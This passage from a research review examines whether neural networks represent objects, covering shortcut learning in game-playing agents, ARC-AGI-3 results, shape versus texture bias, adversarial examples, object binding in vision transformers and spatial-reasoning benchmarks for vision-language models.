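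In the platform game CoinRun, the player runs through a level to reach a coin. A program generates each new level, so the training is already varied, but in the standard version the coin is always at the far end. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it, trained agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure became much rarer when the researchers put the coin in a random place in as few as 2% of the training levels. Varied training helps, but it has to break the particular link that the shortcut depends on. In Pong, nobody knew of such a link until Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree.

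Agents that rely on variety alone also need many examples. Experiments with OpenAI's Procgen, a set of sixteen games with computer-generated levels, showed that agents might need to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

Another proposal is to give the network objects instead of pixels. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents of this kind. Colour changes had little effect on them, as one would expect when the program already knows which object is which. The agents with decision trees did better than an ordinary PPO network, losing less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game works still badly hurt the performance of all the object-based agents. The Pong agent that followed the enemy's paddle had received the ball's exact position in every frame.

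These agents also had an easier task than a pixel network, because their lists of objects came from the console's memory. Delfosse and colleagues tested how much this mattered by hiding 5% of the objects at random and adding errors of about three pixels to the positions of the rest. Agents with a small neural network in place of the tree learned almost as well as before in every game but Kangaroo. An imperfect list of objects may therefore be enough, though an agent still has to work out which objects matter, even with a perfect list.

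### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

Studying programs that play only one game cannot show whether a network can work out the objects in a new game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the researcher François Chollet co-founded, released a benchmark for this in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, 110 of them private. Each takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover even the aim by playing. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

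The games rely on basic ideas about the world: objects persist and collide, shapes can be connected or lie inside one another, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. These ideas are close to the assumptions that helped people in Dubey's experiment. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is

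S = (h / a)²

where a is the player's number of actions and h is a human reference number. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by how many actions they took and uses the person in the middle. A cap limits the reward for beating h. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the reference person scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

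Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that completes the first three levels with twice the reference number of actions therefore scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 10%, for the game.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. A score of 100% means roughly that the agent completed everything as efficiently as the reference people.

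The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation stops an agent after about five times as many actions as a human takes, so an agent scores at least about 4% on any level it completes. The model's average of 0.5% therefore means it seldom got past the first levels, which are easy by design.

The models might have failed to make out the objects in the grid or to work out the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) gives some evidence that the grid was a large part of the difficulty. It rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as similar as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, completed every level of all five. But the public games are easier than the private ones used for the official score, and the text versions could not match the originals exactly because some of the puzzles were inherently spatial.

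The foundation concluded that seeing the grid was not the limiting factor. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness, which is software that organises the model's work. Researchers had designed this harness with some of the public games in mind, and it made no difference in another game. So the model could get the information it needed from the grid in at least one game, though this may still have been harder for it than reading text.

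Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it kept its earlier reasoning from move to move and condensed long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when it also kept its reasoning. The December figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

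| Model | Date | Standard set-up | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The two set-ups use the same model and games, so the gap between them is mostly due to memory. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize found that the model described each game as a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the situation. The Schema Network also planned with rules about objects, but researchers had to supply the objects, whereas GPT-6 Astra worked out for itself what the things on the screen were and how they behaved.

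Smaller systems can do something similar. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open-source language model that runs without internet access. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

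Unlike an Atari network, which starts from random numbers, these models have learned from vast amounts of human writing before they see a game. They may also have practised on similar puzzles. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used the benchmarks' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt did not mention it. Such practice could make the ARC-AGI-3 scores a weaker measure of general intelligence. But the private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so a model cannot do well on them by memorising where a paddle usually is. If developers did train their models on thousands of invented games, the scores would support the argument that networks learn about objects when their training is varied enough.

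## Do image classifiers recognise objects by their shape?

The networks that play Breakout seem to recognise the paddle by its brightness, while a person would go by what it does. Networks that name the objects in photographs might also use different cues from people. People can recognise a cat from its shape alone, as in a line drawing, but a network might rely on the fur.

Most of these networks learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Training rewards the right label, so the network can use any feature that predicts it. To see how far small details can go, researchers built BagNets, convolutional networks that judge each small patch of a picture separately. The score for a class c is the average over all N patches:

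score(c) = (1/N) · Σ e(c, patch)

Here e(c, patch) is how strongly a patch suggests class c. If 300 of 1,000 patches show wrinkled grey skin and each gives "elephant" 5 points, they add 1.5 to its score, wherever they are in the picture. The elephant's outline doesn't affect the score, except for the short stretches of it that fit inside a patch.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that a BagNet using patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its five best guesses for 70% of pictures. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure was 86%. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (CNN) that can combine information from the whole picture, reached 93%.

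### A cat with elephant skin

ResNet-50 could use shape, but these scores don't show whether it does. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made pictures in which shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine pictures of objects with pictures of textures. One of the 1,280 results has a cat's shape and the texture of elephant skin.

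People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. Four convolutional networks classified the same pictures. The researchers calculated each one's shape bias as

B = n(shape) / (n(shape) + n(texture))

where n(shape) is the number of answers that matched the shape and n(texture) the number that matched the texture. Other answers don't count. People had a shape bias of 96%. The networks' figures were 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16.

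The team then redrew all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%. It also classified images with most kinds of distortion more accurately, though not blurred ones. The network's design therefore allowed it to classify by shape, but training on ordinary photographs did little to encourage this.

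### Is it texture or local shape?

In 2018, Nicholas Baker and colleagues also tested shape, using silhouettes, which have no texture inside. A convolutional network could name some of them. The team rearranged the silhouettes to destroy the overall shape while keeping local features of the outline. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the network gave the same labels as before. When the team instead changed the fine detail of the outline and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty and the network failed. The network was therefore using the shape of short stretches of edge rather than the overall shape.

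In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and criticised the cat-and-elephant test. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture is more likely to choose the texture's category. The texture pictures also contain bits of shape and colour. People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

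Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of making the cues compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into squares and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, smoothed the surfaces to reduce texture, or removed the colour. They tested 20 people and 12 networks. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
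|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling 36 squares of an image leaves most of the texture in place, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have done well, but ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet, which may explain some of the loss. CLIP, a vision transformer that learned by matching pictures with captions, came closest to people.

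In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the original conflict pictures are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could answer with any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. The bias formula doesn't reflect this, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. On cleaner pictures that the team made, ResNet-50 showed no preference for texture. But they presented shape and texture in separate pictures, so their test measures how well a network can use each cue, not which one it follows when the two conflict.

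The older networks favoured texture in the conflict pictures, but that is weak evidence about how they recognise ordinary photographs. Baker's and Burgert's results suggest that these networks relied heavily on local detail of any kind, including short pieces of outline.

### Familiar objects in odd poses

Turning a school bus on its side changes its outline in a picture but keeps its colour and most of its surface detail. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated and moved computer models of objects, rendered them as pictures, and searched for views that a classifier got wrong. The network recognised the objects easily in their usual poses, but it misclassified 97% of all possible poses. Depending on the angle, it labelled a school bus as a garbage truck, a punching bag or a snowplough. Some of these views might puzzle a person too, so the 97% doesn't measure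 the gap between networks and people.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) found that people were very good at recognising such objects. The vision networks did much worse, as did language models that accept pictures, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Gemini 1.5 was the exception and did very well. These models are now several generations old, but Gemini's result already showed that not all neural networks had this weakness.

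When people had only a brief look, their accuracy fell to the networks' level, though their mistakes still differed from the networks'. Extra time evidently helps people work out what they are seeing. This fits an older finding, described in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), that people take longer to recognise an object the further it is turned from upright. A standard image classifier runs through its layers once, no matter how difficult the picture is.

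More training pictures would probably help, but photographs of overturned buses are rare, and it would be hard to collect enough unusual views of every kind of object. Another approach is to train networks on several views of the same object. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports that networks trained this way match people at judging three-dimensional shape, a task that standard vision models fail.

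### Adversarial examples

An odd pose changes a picture a lot, but networks can also give completely wrong answers after changes so small that people usually can't see them. Pictures altered in this way are called adversarial examples. In a well-known example by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a network classified a picture as a panda with 58% confidence. After a tiny change to every pixel, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

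The attacker solves an optimisation problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the list of brightness values in the picture, δ is the list of changes to those values and y is the correct label. The loss L is higher when the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The limit ε keeps each change too small to notice.

A very simple classifier shows why this works. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, each between 0 and 255. Suppose the classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero:

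s = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

Suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and a picture of a cat scores 50. The attacker moves each value by one step, down if its weight is positive and up if its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by about 150.5, to −100.5, and the answer is no longer "cat".

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. They would typically total 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.4, which is too little to change the answer. The attack works because every change pushes the score in the same direction. Its effect grows with the number of values, so in a picture with only 100 values, the same attack would lower the score by 0.1.

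A deep network isn't a single weighted sum, but for very small changes to a picture it behaves roughly like one. The attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each value would raise the loss, and moves every value by ε in that direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. An adversarial pattern made for one network often fools other networks, even ones trained separately.

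### Real features or overlapping ones?

The arithmetic explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces networks that respond to them. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested in 2019 that photographs may contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the class. A network would learn to use these patterns because they improve its score, and an attacker could then alter them without changing anything a person would look at.

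They tested the idea by changing pictures so that a network would give each one a randomly chosen wrong label. For example, the network might now label a picture as a cat when a person would still call it a dog. They then trained a new network on these pictures with the wrong labels. The new network classified 63% of unaltered test pictures correctly, choosing from ten classes. It must have learned something about cats from patterns that people couldn't see in pictures of other things.

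*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a different explanation. Suppose a layer of a network represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of its activity. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most pictures, the network can represent many more features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then also activates others a little.

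In ordinary pictures few features are active at once, so this interference stays small and the network can learn to ignore it. An attacker can make it add up. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1. Activating each of them by 0.2 adds

50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1

to the "cat" feature, which could be as much as a real cat would add.

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units, and varied how much the features overlapped by changing how rare the features were. More overlap generally made the networks easier to attack, apart from one dip in vulnerability. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced the overlap.

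The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet-18, is less direct because nobody can yet control the amount of overlap in such a network. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into individual features. The autoencoders described attack-resistant versions of ResNet-18 more accurately than ordinary ones, which suggests that the resistant versions had less overlap. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Interference could explain this increase, but so could an attack on many faint, real patterns.

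The two explanations are compatible. Gorton and Lewis argue that overlapping features would also account for Ilyas's result, since an attack works by activating combinations of features that are each useful. But the explanations differ on how bad the network's mistake is. If Ilyas is right, the altered picture contains real evidence for the wrong label, which people happen to ignore, whereas interference between features may make the network's "cat" feature respond without any such evidence.

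### Newer networks and the arrangement of parts

Shape bias has risen a lot since 2018. In 2023 Google tested ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion adjustable numbers, on the conflict pictures and measured a shape bias of 87%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar effect in much smaller networks whose training imitates how human vision develops.

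Vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model, have a stronger shape bias than the image network inside them. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) adds that the wording of the prompt can shift this bias. If so, the model must have information about both shape and texture, and its usual answer shows only which one it relies on more.

A network can also have a high shape bias because it uses texture less, without being any better at recognising shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from,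 guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time.

| Network | What it learned from | Pairs with both animals right |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | labelled pictures | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | labelled pictures | 17% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | labelled pictures | 24% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | pictures without labels | 61% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | pictures with captions | 78% |

The transformer trained on labelled pictures and SigLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet, so ordinary accuracy doesn't reflect this difference. The best networks scored close to people. BagNets did badly, which suggests that a network can't work out the answer from the details where neighbouring pieces meet.

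Doshi and colleagues also restricted where each patch in a middle layer of DINOv2 could draw information from. The score dropped sharply when patches could use only nearby patches, but hardly changed when they could use only more distant ones. The network was therefore combining information from across the picture to recognise the animals.

Training on painted textures, as in the 2018 study, greatly increased networks' shape bias but barely improved their scores on the rearranged animals. Training against adversarial attacks had the same result. Across 86 networks, these anagram scores also correlated more strongly with performance on noisy pictures (0.81) than shape bias did (0.62).

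### Which patches belong to the same object?

A network could recognise an arrangement of parts without separating the objects in a scene. To represent a photograph of two dogs and a chair as three objects, a system has to keep track of which image patches belong to which object. Cognitive scientists call this binding, and some have doubted that vision transformers can do it, because they have no built-in mechanism for it.

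Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for it with a probe. The probe takes a network's internal activity for two patches, x and y, and calculates a score of the form

s(x, y) = xᵀWy + b

where training sets W and b so that the score is high when the patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. With the large version of DINOv2, the probe was right 90.2% of the time. It reached 82.9% with CLIP, but only 76.3% with MAE, a transformer that learned by filling in missing parts of pictures. So the information depends on what a network learned to do and doesn't come automatically with the design.

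The team tested whether the network was simply grouping everything of one class together, using a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The probe could distinguish the individual cars in DINOv2's middle layers, but in later layers it increasingly grouped all the cars as one object.

Li and colleagues also took the part of the network's activity that the probe used and shuffled it among the patches of each picture. The network then marked out individual objects less accurately, and its score on a standard measure of overlap with the correct outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. This is some evidence that the information matters for such tasks, but the shuffling may have disturbed other information too. The team doesn't claim to have shown that binding causes good performance.

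The overall accuracy of 90% hides a weakness at long range. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a similar probe links two patches of the same object when they are a distance d apart:

P(d) = a · e^(−d/λ) + c

On one set of photographs, the link for the newer DINOv3 was strongest between neighbouring patches and weakened with distance towards a lowest level, c, of about 0.43. The amount above c shrank by nearly two thirds over each distance λ, which was about 5.5 patches. In another set, accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5% for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest. The probe also had more trouble separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes.

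This resembles KataGo's trouble with large rings of stones, because both networks group things well at short range but less reliably at long range. But the probe measures only whether the information is easy to read from pairs of patches. DINOv2 also needs long-range connections to recognise the rearranged animals, so it can evidently combine distant parts of a picture in other ways.

### Different cues, fragility and missing objects

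People who cite these failures often treat three claims as one: that networks use different cues from people, that they are fragile, and that they have no representation of objects. One of these could be true of a network without the others. For example, a network could represent objects well and still be easy to fool with an adversarial pattern.

There is good evidence that older convolutional networks used different cues from people, relying much more on local detail. Many newer networks recognise shapes very well but still don't see quite as people do. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes, and 34 of them were more accurate than the ten people who saw the same pictures. Only four of those 34 agreed with people about which silhouettes were hard as closely as people agreed with one another. The image networks were tested using simple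 classifiers fitted to other silhouettes, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the 2018 study.

There is also strong evidence that image classifiers are fragile, even when they go by shape. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) made pictures of shapes wiped into a fogged mirror, with an unrelated scene visible through the clear part. DINOv2 named 54% of the shapes when they appeared plainly on a mirror, 15% after the researchers added fog, and 6.5% once the scene was visible as well, so most of the loss came before there was any conflicting content.

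On 500 pictures selected from the finished ones, with ten possible answers, people were right about 70% of the time and seven image networks between 4% and 30%. On nearly the same selection, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 79% and GPT-6 Luna 52%. So at least one current model does better than people on pictures that ordinary image networks mostly get wrong.

The claim that networks have no representation of objects is the least well supported. Li's results, although incomplete, contradict it for several large vision transformers. ResNet-50's poor score on the rearranged animals suggests that it represents whole shapes badly, but a wrong answer alone can't show that the information is missing. Vadaei and colleagues trained a probe on DINOv2's activity for the foggy pictures. The probe chose the right category out of 100 for 36% of new pictures, while DINOv2's own classifier was right for 6%. The classifier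 had 1,000 labels to choose from, which explains part of the gap, and the probe may have used something other than the outline. Still, the network's activity probably contained more information about the object than its answers showed.

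## Can vision models reason about layout and movement in space?

A network can recognise a chair and a door in a photograph without being able to tell how far apart they are, or which would be on the left for someone standing elsewhere in the room. Researchers mostly test this spatial knowledge by asking vision-language models questions about pictures or videos. The tests cover several abilities, and a model that is good at one can be poor at another.

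| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Relations in a flat picture | Do these two circles overlap? |
| Distance and size | How many metres is the sofa from the door? |
| Change of viewpoint | If you stood by the bed and faced the window, where would the desk be? |
| Remembering a place | What is the shortest way back to the kitchen? |
| Persistence and movement of objects | A ball rolls behind a screen. Is it still there when the screen drops? |

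### Overlapping circles and crossing lines

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models on BlindTest, a set of seven tasks with simple shapes. The tasks included judging whether two circles overlapped, how many times two bent lines crossed, and which letter of a word had a red oval around it. The team assumed that people would get everything right. The models averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%.

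Some of the mistakes seem to come from the models' familiarity with common images. All four models could usually count five overlapping circles, but three of them almost always failed with six. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time, probably because the Olympic logo has five overlapping circles. The models were also much better at counting a table's rows and columns when its cells contained words, as they do in most documents.

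Moving the shapes further apart raised the scores, in some cases to nearly 100%. The models therefore understood the questions and could count, but they had trouble with shapes that touched or overlapped.

### Walks through mazes and rooms

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPACE, a benchmark of 15 tasks based on experiments with animals and people. In five of them, the model watches a video of a walk through a simulated environment and then must judge directions or distances between landmarks, pick out the correct map, retrace the route, or find a shortcut. Psychologists have used shortcut tests since Edward Tolman's work in the 1940s, because an animal that takes a direct path it has never travelled must know something about the layout.

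After watching the first-person video, people chose the right direction 83% of the time and the right map 97% of the time. GPT-4o scored 32% and 33%, where guessing would score 25%. It scored 6 out of 100 on finding shortcuts. Another task showed a flat picture of scattered objects and required pointing to one object from the viewpoint of someone standing next to a second and facing a third. People were right 80% of the time, and no model did better than 28%.

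Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, used real places. Their benchmark, VSI-Bench, has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos that people filmed while moving through homes, offices and factories. Some questions ask for a measurement, and for these the score depends on the relative error:

e = |guess − true value| / true value

A guess scores 10% for each of ten limits (5%, 10%, and so on up to 50%) that its error is below. If two objects are 3 metres apart and the model guesses 4 metres, the error is 33%. That is below the limits of 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, so the guess scores 40%.

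People averaged 79%, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 33 points lower. The gap was much smaller on measurement questions than on the others, because people are also poor at guessing exact sizes. On questions about a room's layout and the order in which things appeared, people scored between 94% and 100%.

### Judging a direction from another viewpoint

Suppose a video shows a bedroom, and the question is whether a person standing at the door and facing the bed has the window on their left or right. On a floor plan marked in metres, the door is at (0, 0), the bed at (0, 4) and the window at (−3, 3). The camera is at (0, 7), on the far side of the bed.

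A system that has worked out this plan can take the arrow from the door to the bed, f = (0, 4), and the arrow from the door to the window, w = (−3, 3), and calculate

c = f₁w₂ − f₂w₁ = 0 × 3 − 4 × (−3) = 12

d = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = 0 × (−3) + 4 × 3 = 12

A positive c means the window is on the left, and a positive d means it is in front. The angle is arctan(12/12), or 45 degrees. The same calculation works for any standing point and viewing direction.

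A system without a plan of the room might follow the video instead and answer "right", because the camera looks back towards the door and turns right from the bed to the window. Gemini 1.5 Pro made this kind of mistake in an example that Yang and colleagues describe. The camera had panned right from a bed to a window, and the model answered that one must turn right, although a person coming from the door would have to turn left.

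The system could avoid the mistake with a rule, such as swapping left and right whenever the camera looks back towards the door. That works here because the door, the bed and the camera are in a straight line. If the camera were in the corner at (3, 7), an object at (−1, 1) would be to the left of the bed both in the video and for the person at the door, so the rule would give the wrong answer. Correct answers from many viewpoints are therefore much better evidence that a model has anything like a map than a single correct answer, which is weak evidence.

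### Scores in late 2026

The scores above are from 2024 models, and the best models have become much better since. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (September 2026) compared six leading models on 55 benchmarks. On spatial reasoning about flat pictures, GPT-6 Astra averaged 96.0%, against 95.8% for people. On questions that involve depth or several viewpoints, it averaged 89.6%, against 94.1% for people and 77.2% for the next-best model.

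The 55 benchmarks included BlindTest and VSI-Bench, but the study gives only averages for groups of tests. In the video-understanding group, which appears to include VSI-Bench, the best model scored 75.6% and people scored 82.6%. Nobody seems to have repeated SPACE with the newest models, so its near-chance scores are weak evidence of what those models can do.

GPT-6 Astra can also use spatial relations to act. In Rasheed's navigation test, it had only its own camera view and no map, and it reached its target in 78% of runs. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes robot tasks in which the model must find the right black bowl by its position, such as between a plate and a small dish, and put it on the plate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts, while π0.5, a model built to control robots, succeeded in 1% in one version of the tasks and 20% in another.

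Vision models are still weak at exact measurement. GPT-6 Astra's error in reconstructing a scene in three dimensions was 2.3 times that of a specialised program. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) reports that, in a test of 500 questions about 20 scenes, GPT-6 Astra was right about height 98% of the time but about distance only 27% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's overall score was slightly lower than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from 2025.

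Vision models could still improve a lot on several harder tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduced ActiveVision, whose tasks include counting the connected pieces of a drawing. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) introduced SpatialGen-Bench, where the gap between people and models was widest on questions about perspective. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has 522 tasks about images and videos, including one on whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor.

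| Test | Model | Model's score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveVision, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% |
| SpatialGen-Bench, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 61.0% | 87.8% |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | – |
| *Ropedia Xperience 2*, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 71.8% | – |

The July results predate GPT-6 Astra and may already be out of date. ActiveVision is also small, with only five questions for each of its 17 tasks and three people to compare the models with. But bad luck is unlikely to explain the models' failure on it, since GPT-5.5 got every question wrong in 11 of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* fell to 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures and videos, so it gets most of its answers from them.

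Progress has also been uneven across abilities that look alike. *VRIQ* (2026) found that three leading models from that year scored between 55% and 85% on puzzles about rotating flat figures, but averaged only 35% on puzzles about picturing solid shapes. Even very simple spatial relations can be difficult for models. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four products could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart point. In its fast mode, GPT was correct 97% of the time and Gemini 43%. Gemini gave almost the same answers every time, and when it was wrong, it mostly answered "right".

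### Poor vision, too little practice or no map?

In two small open models, the vision network captured the information needed to answer correctly, but the language model failed to turn it into the right answer. Many of these systems process the image before the question plays any part, so the vision network may discard detail that matters. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested for this with probes on the two models' vision networks. The probes could tell whether two circles overlapped, or how often two lines crossed, with at least 99.47% accuracy. In another comparison, two models had identical vision networks but language models of very different sizes, and the one with the larger language model was far better at naming the circled letter.

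SPACE tests the same explanation more broadly, because most of its tasks come as both pictures and grids of text characters. If a model fails only because it processes images poorly, it should do well on the text versions. The table shows accuracy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for people, and guessing gives 25% in every row.

| Task | Claude, pictures | Claude, text | People, text |
|---|---|---|---|
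| Remember the order in which blocks light up | 57% | 98% | 100% |
| Add two grids of dots | 48% | 92% | 98% |
| Point to an object from another viewpoint | 22% | 50% | 75% |
| Judge a direction after a walk | 29% | 29% | 67% |

In the two memory tasks at the top, the model's main problem was evidently reading the pictures. Text also helped with the change of viewpoint, but it made no difference after a walk. In that task, the model had to combine a series of small overhead views, one for each position along the route, into a single layout, and better vision alone would not have been enough.

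Perhaps the models' training data included too few spatial examples, since few texts or captions describe a room from several viewpoints. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a large collection of spatial questions. The best model reached 68.8% on VSI-Bench, over 20 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro scored in 2024. It also scored 85.7% on MindCube, a test in which a model sees a scene from a few positions and must infer what is out of view. People score about 95% on a sample of MindCube questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

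Training on spatial questions helps, but it may teach models the form of the questions as well as the skill. *SpatialDuet* (2026) excludes a model that scored 91.2% on one spatial benchmark from its comparison, because that model had trained on questions built from similar templates. The best model in the comparison scored 82.6%. On the wider range of tasks in SpatialGen-Bench, the specially trained Spatial-MLLM scored 33%, far below the general-purpose GPT-5.4. Its training had improved particular skills without producing a general spatial ability.

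The remaining explanation is that the models see the objects well enough but don't combine them into a usable map. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro mark the position of each object on a 10-by-10 grid. The distance between nearby objects on this map was right to within one square 64% of the time, but accuracy fell sharply for objects further apart. The model seemed to have several local maps instead of one for the whole room.

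The team then tested whether a map would help the model judge which of several objects was closest to another:

| What the model had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video only | 46% |
| Video and a map it had drawn itself | 56% |
| Video and the true map, 10 by 10 squares | 66% |
| Video and the true map, 20 by 20 squares | 78% |

The second row is the most informative because the model's own map raised the score by ten points without adding any new information. A true map adds information that the model may have failed to see in the video, so it could make up for poor vision as well as for a missing map. Extra steps alone seem unlikely to explain the gain from the model's own map, since asking the model to reason step by step in words lowered its score on VSI-Bench as a whole by about four points. So the model did better once it had put what it knew into a map, which it had not done unprompted.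 It still got 22% of the questions wrong with the most detailed true map, so it also made mistakes in using one.

Newer models also benefit from being given a map. *World2Mind* (2026) describes a tool that builds a map of the scene independent of any viewpoint and gives it to the model. The tool raised average VSI-Bench scores by 7.3% for GPT-5.2 and 17.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Reasoning in words has also become more useful, since GPT-6 Astra scored higher on flat spatial problems in Rasheed's study when it reasoned for longer. Nobody appears to have run experiments like Yang's on GPT-6 Astra, so it isn't clear whether the model now builds a map of the whole room or has become better at working around the lack of one.

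### Surprise at impossible events

A map of a room shows where things are, but a person also expects a ball that rolls behind a sofa to still exist. Psychologists can't ask babies about this, so they use the violation-of-expectation method, which measures how long babies look at possible and impossible events. A baby who looks longer at the impossible event presumably expected something else.

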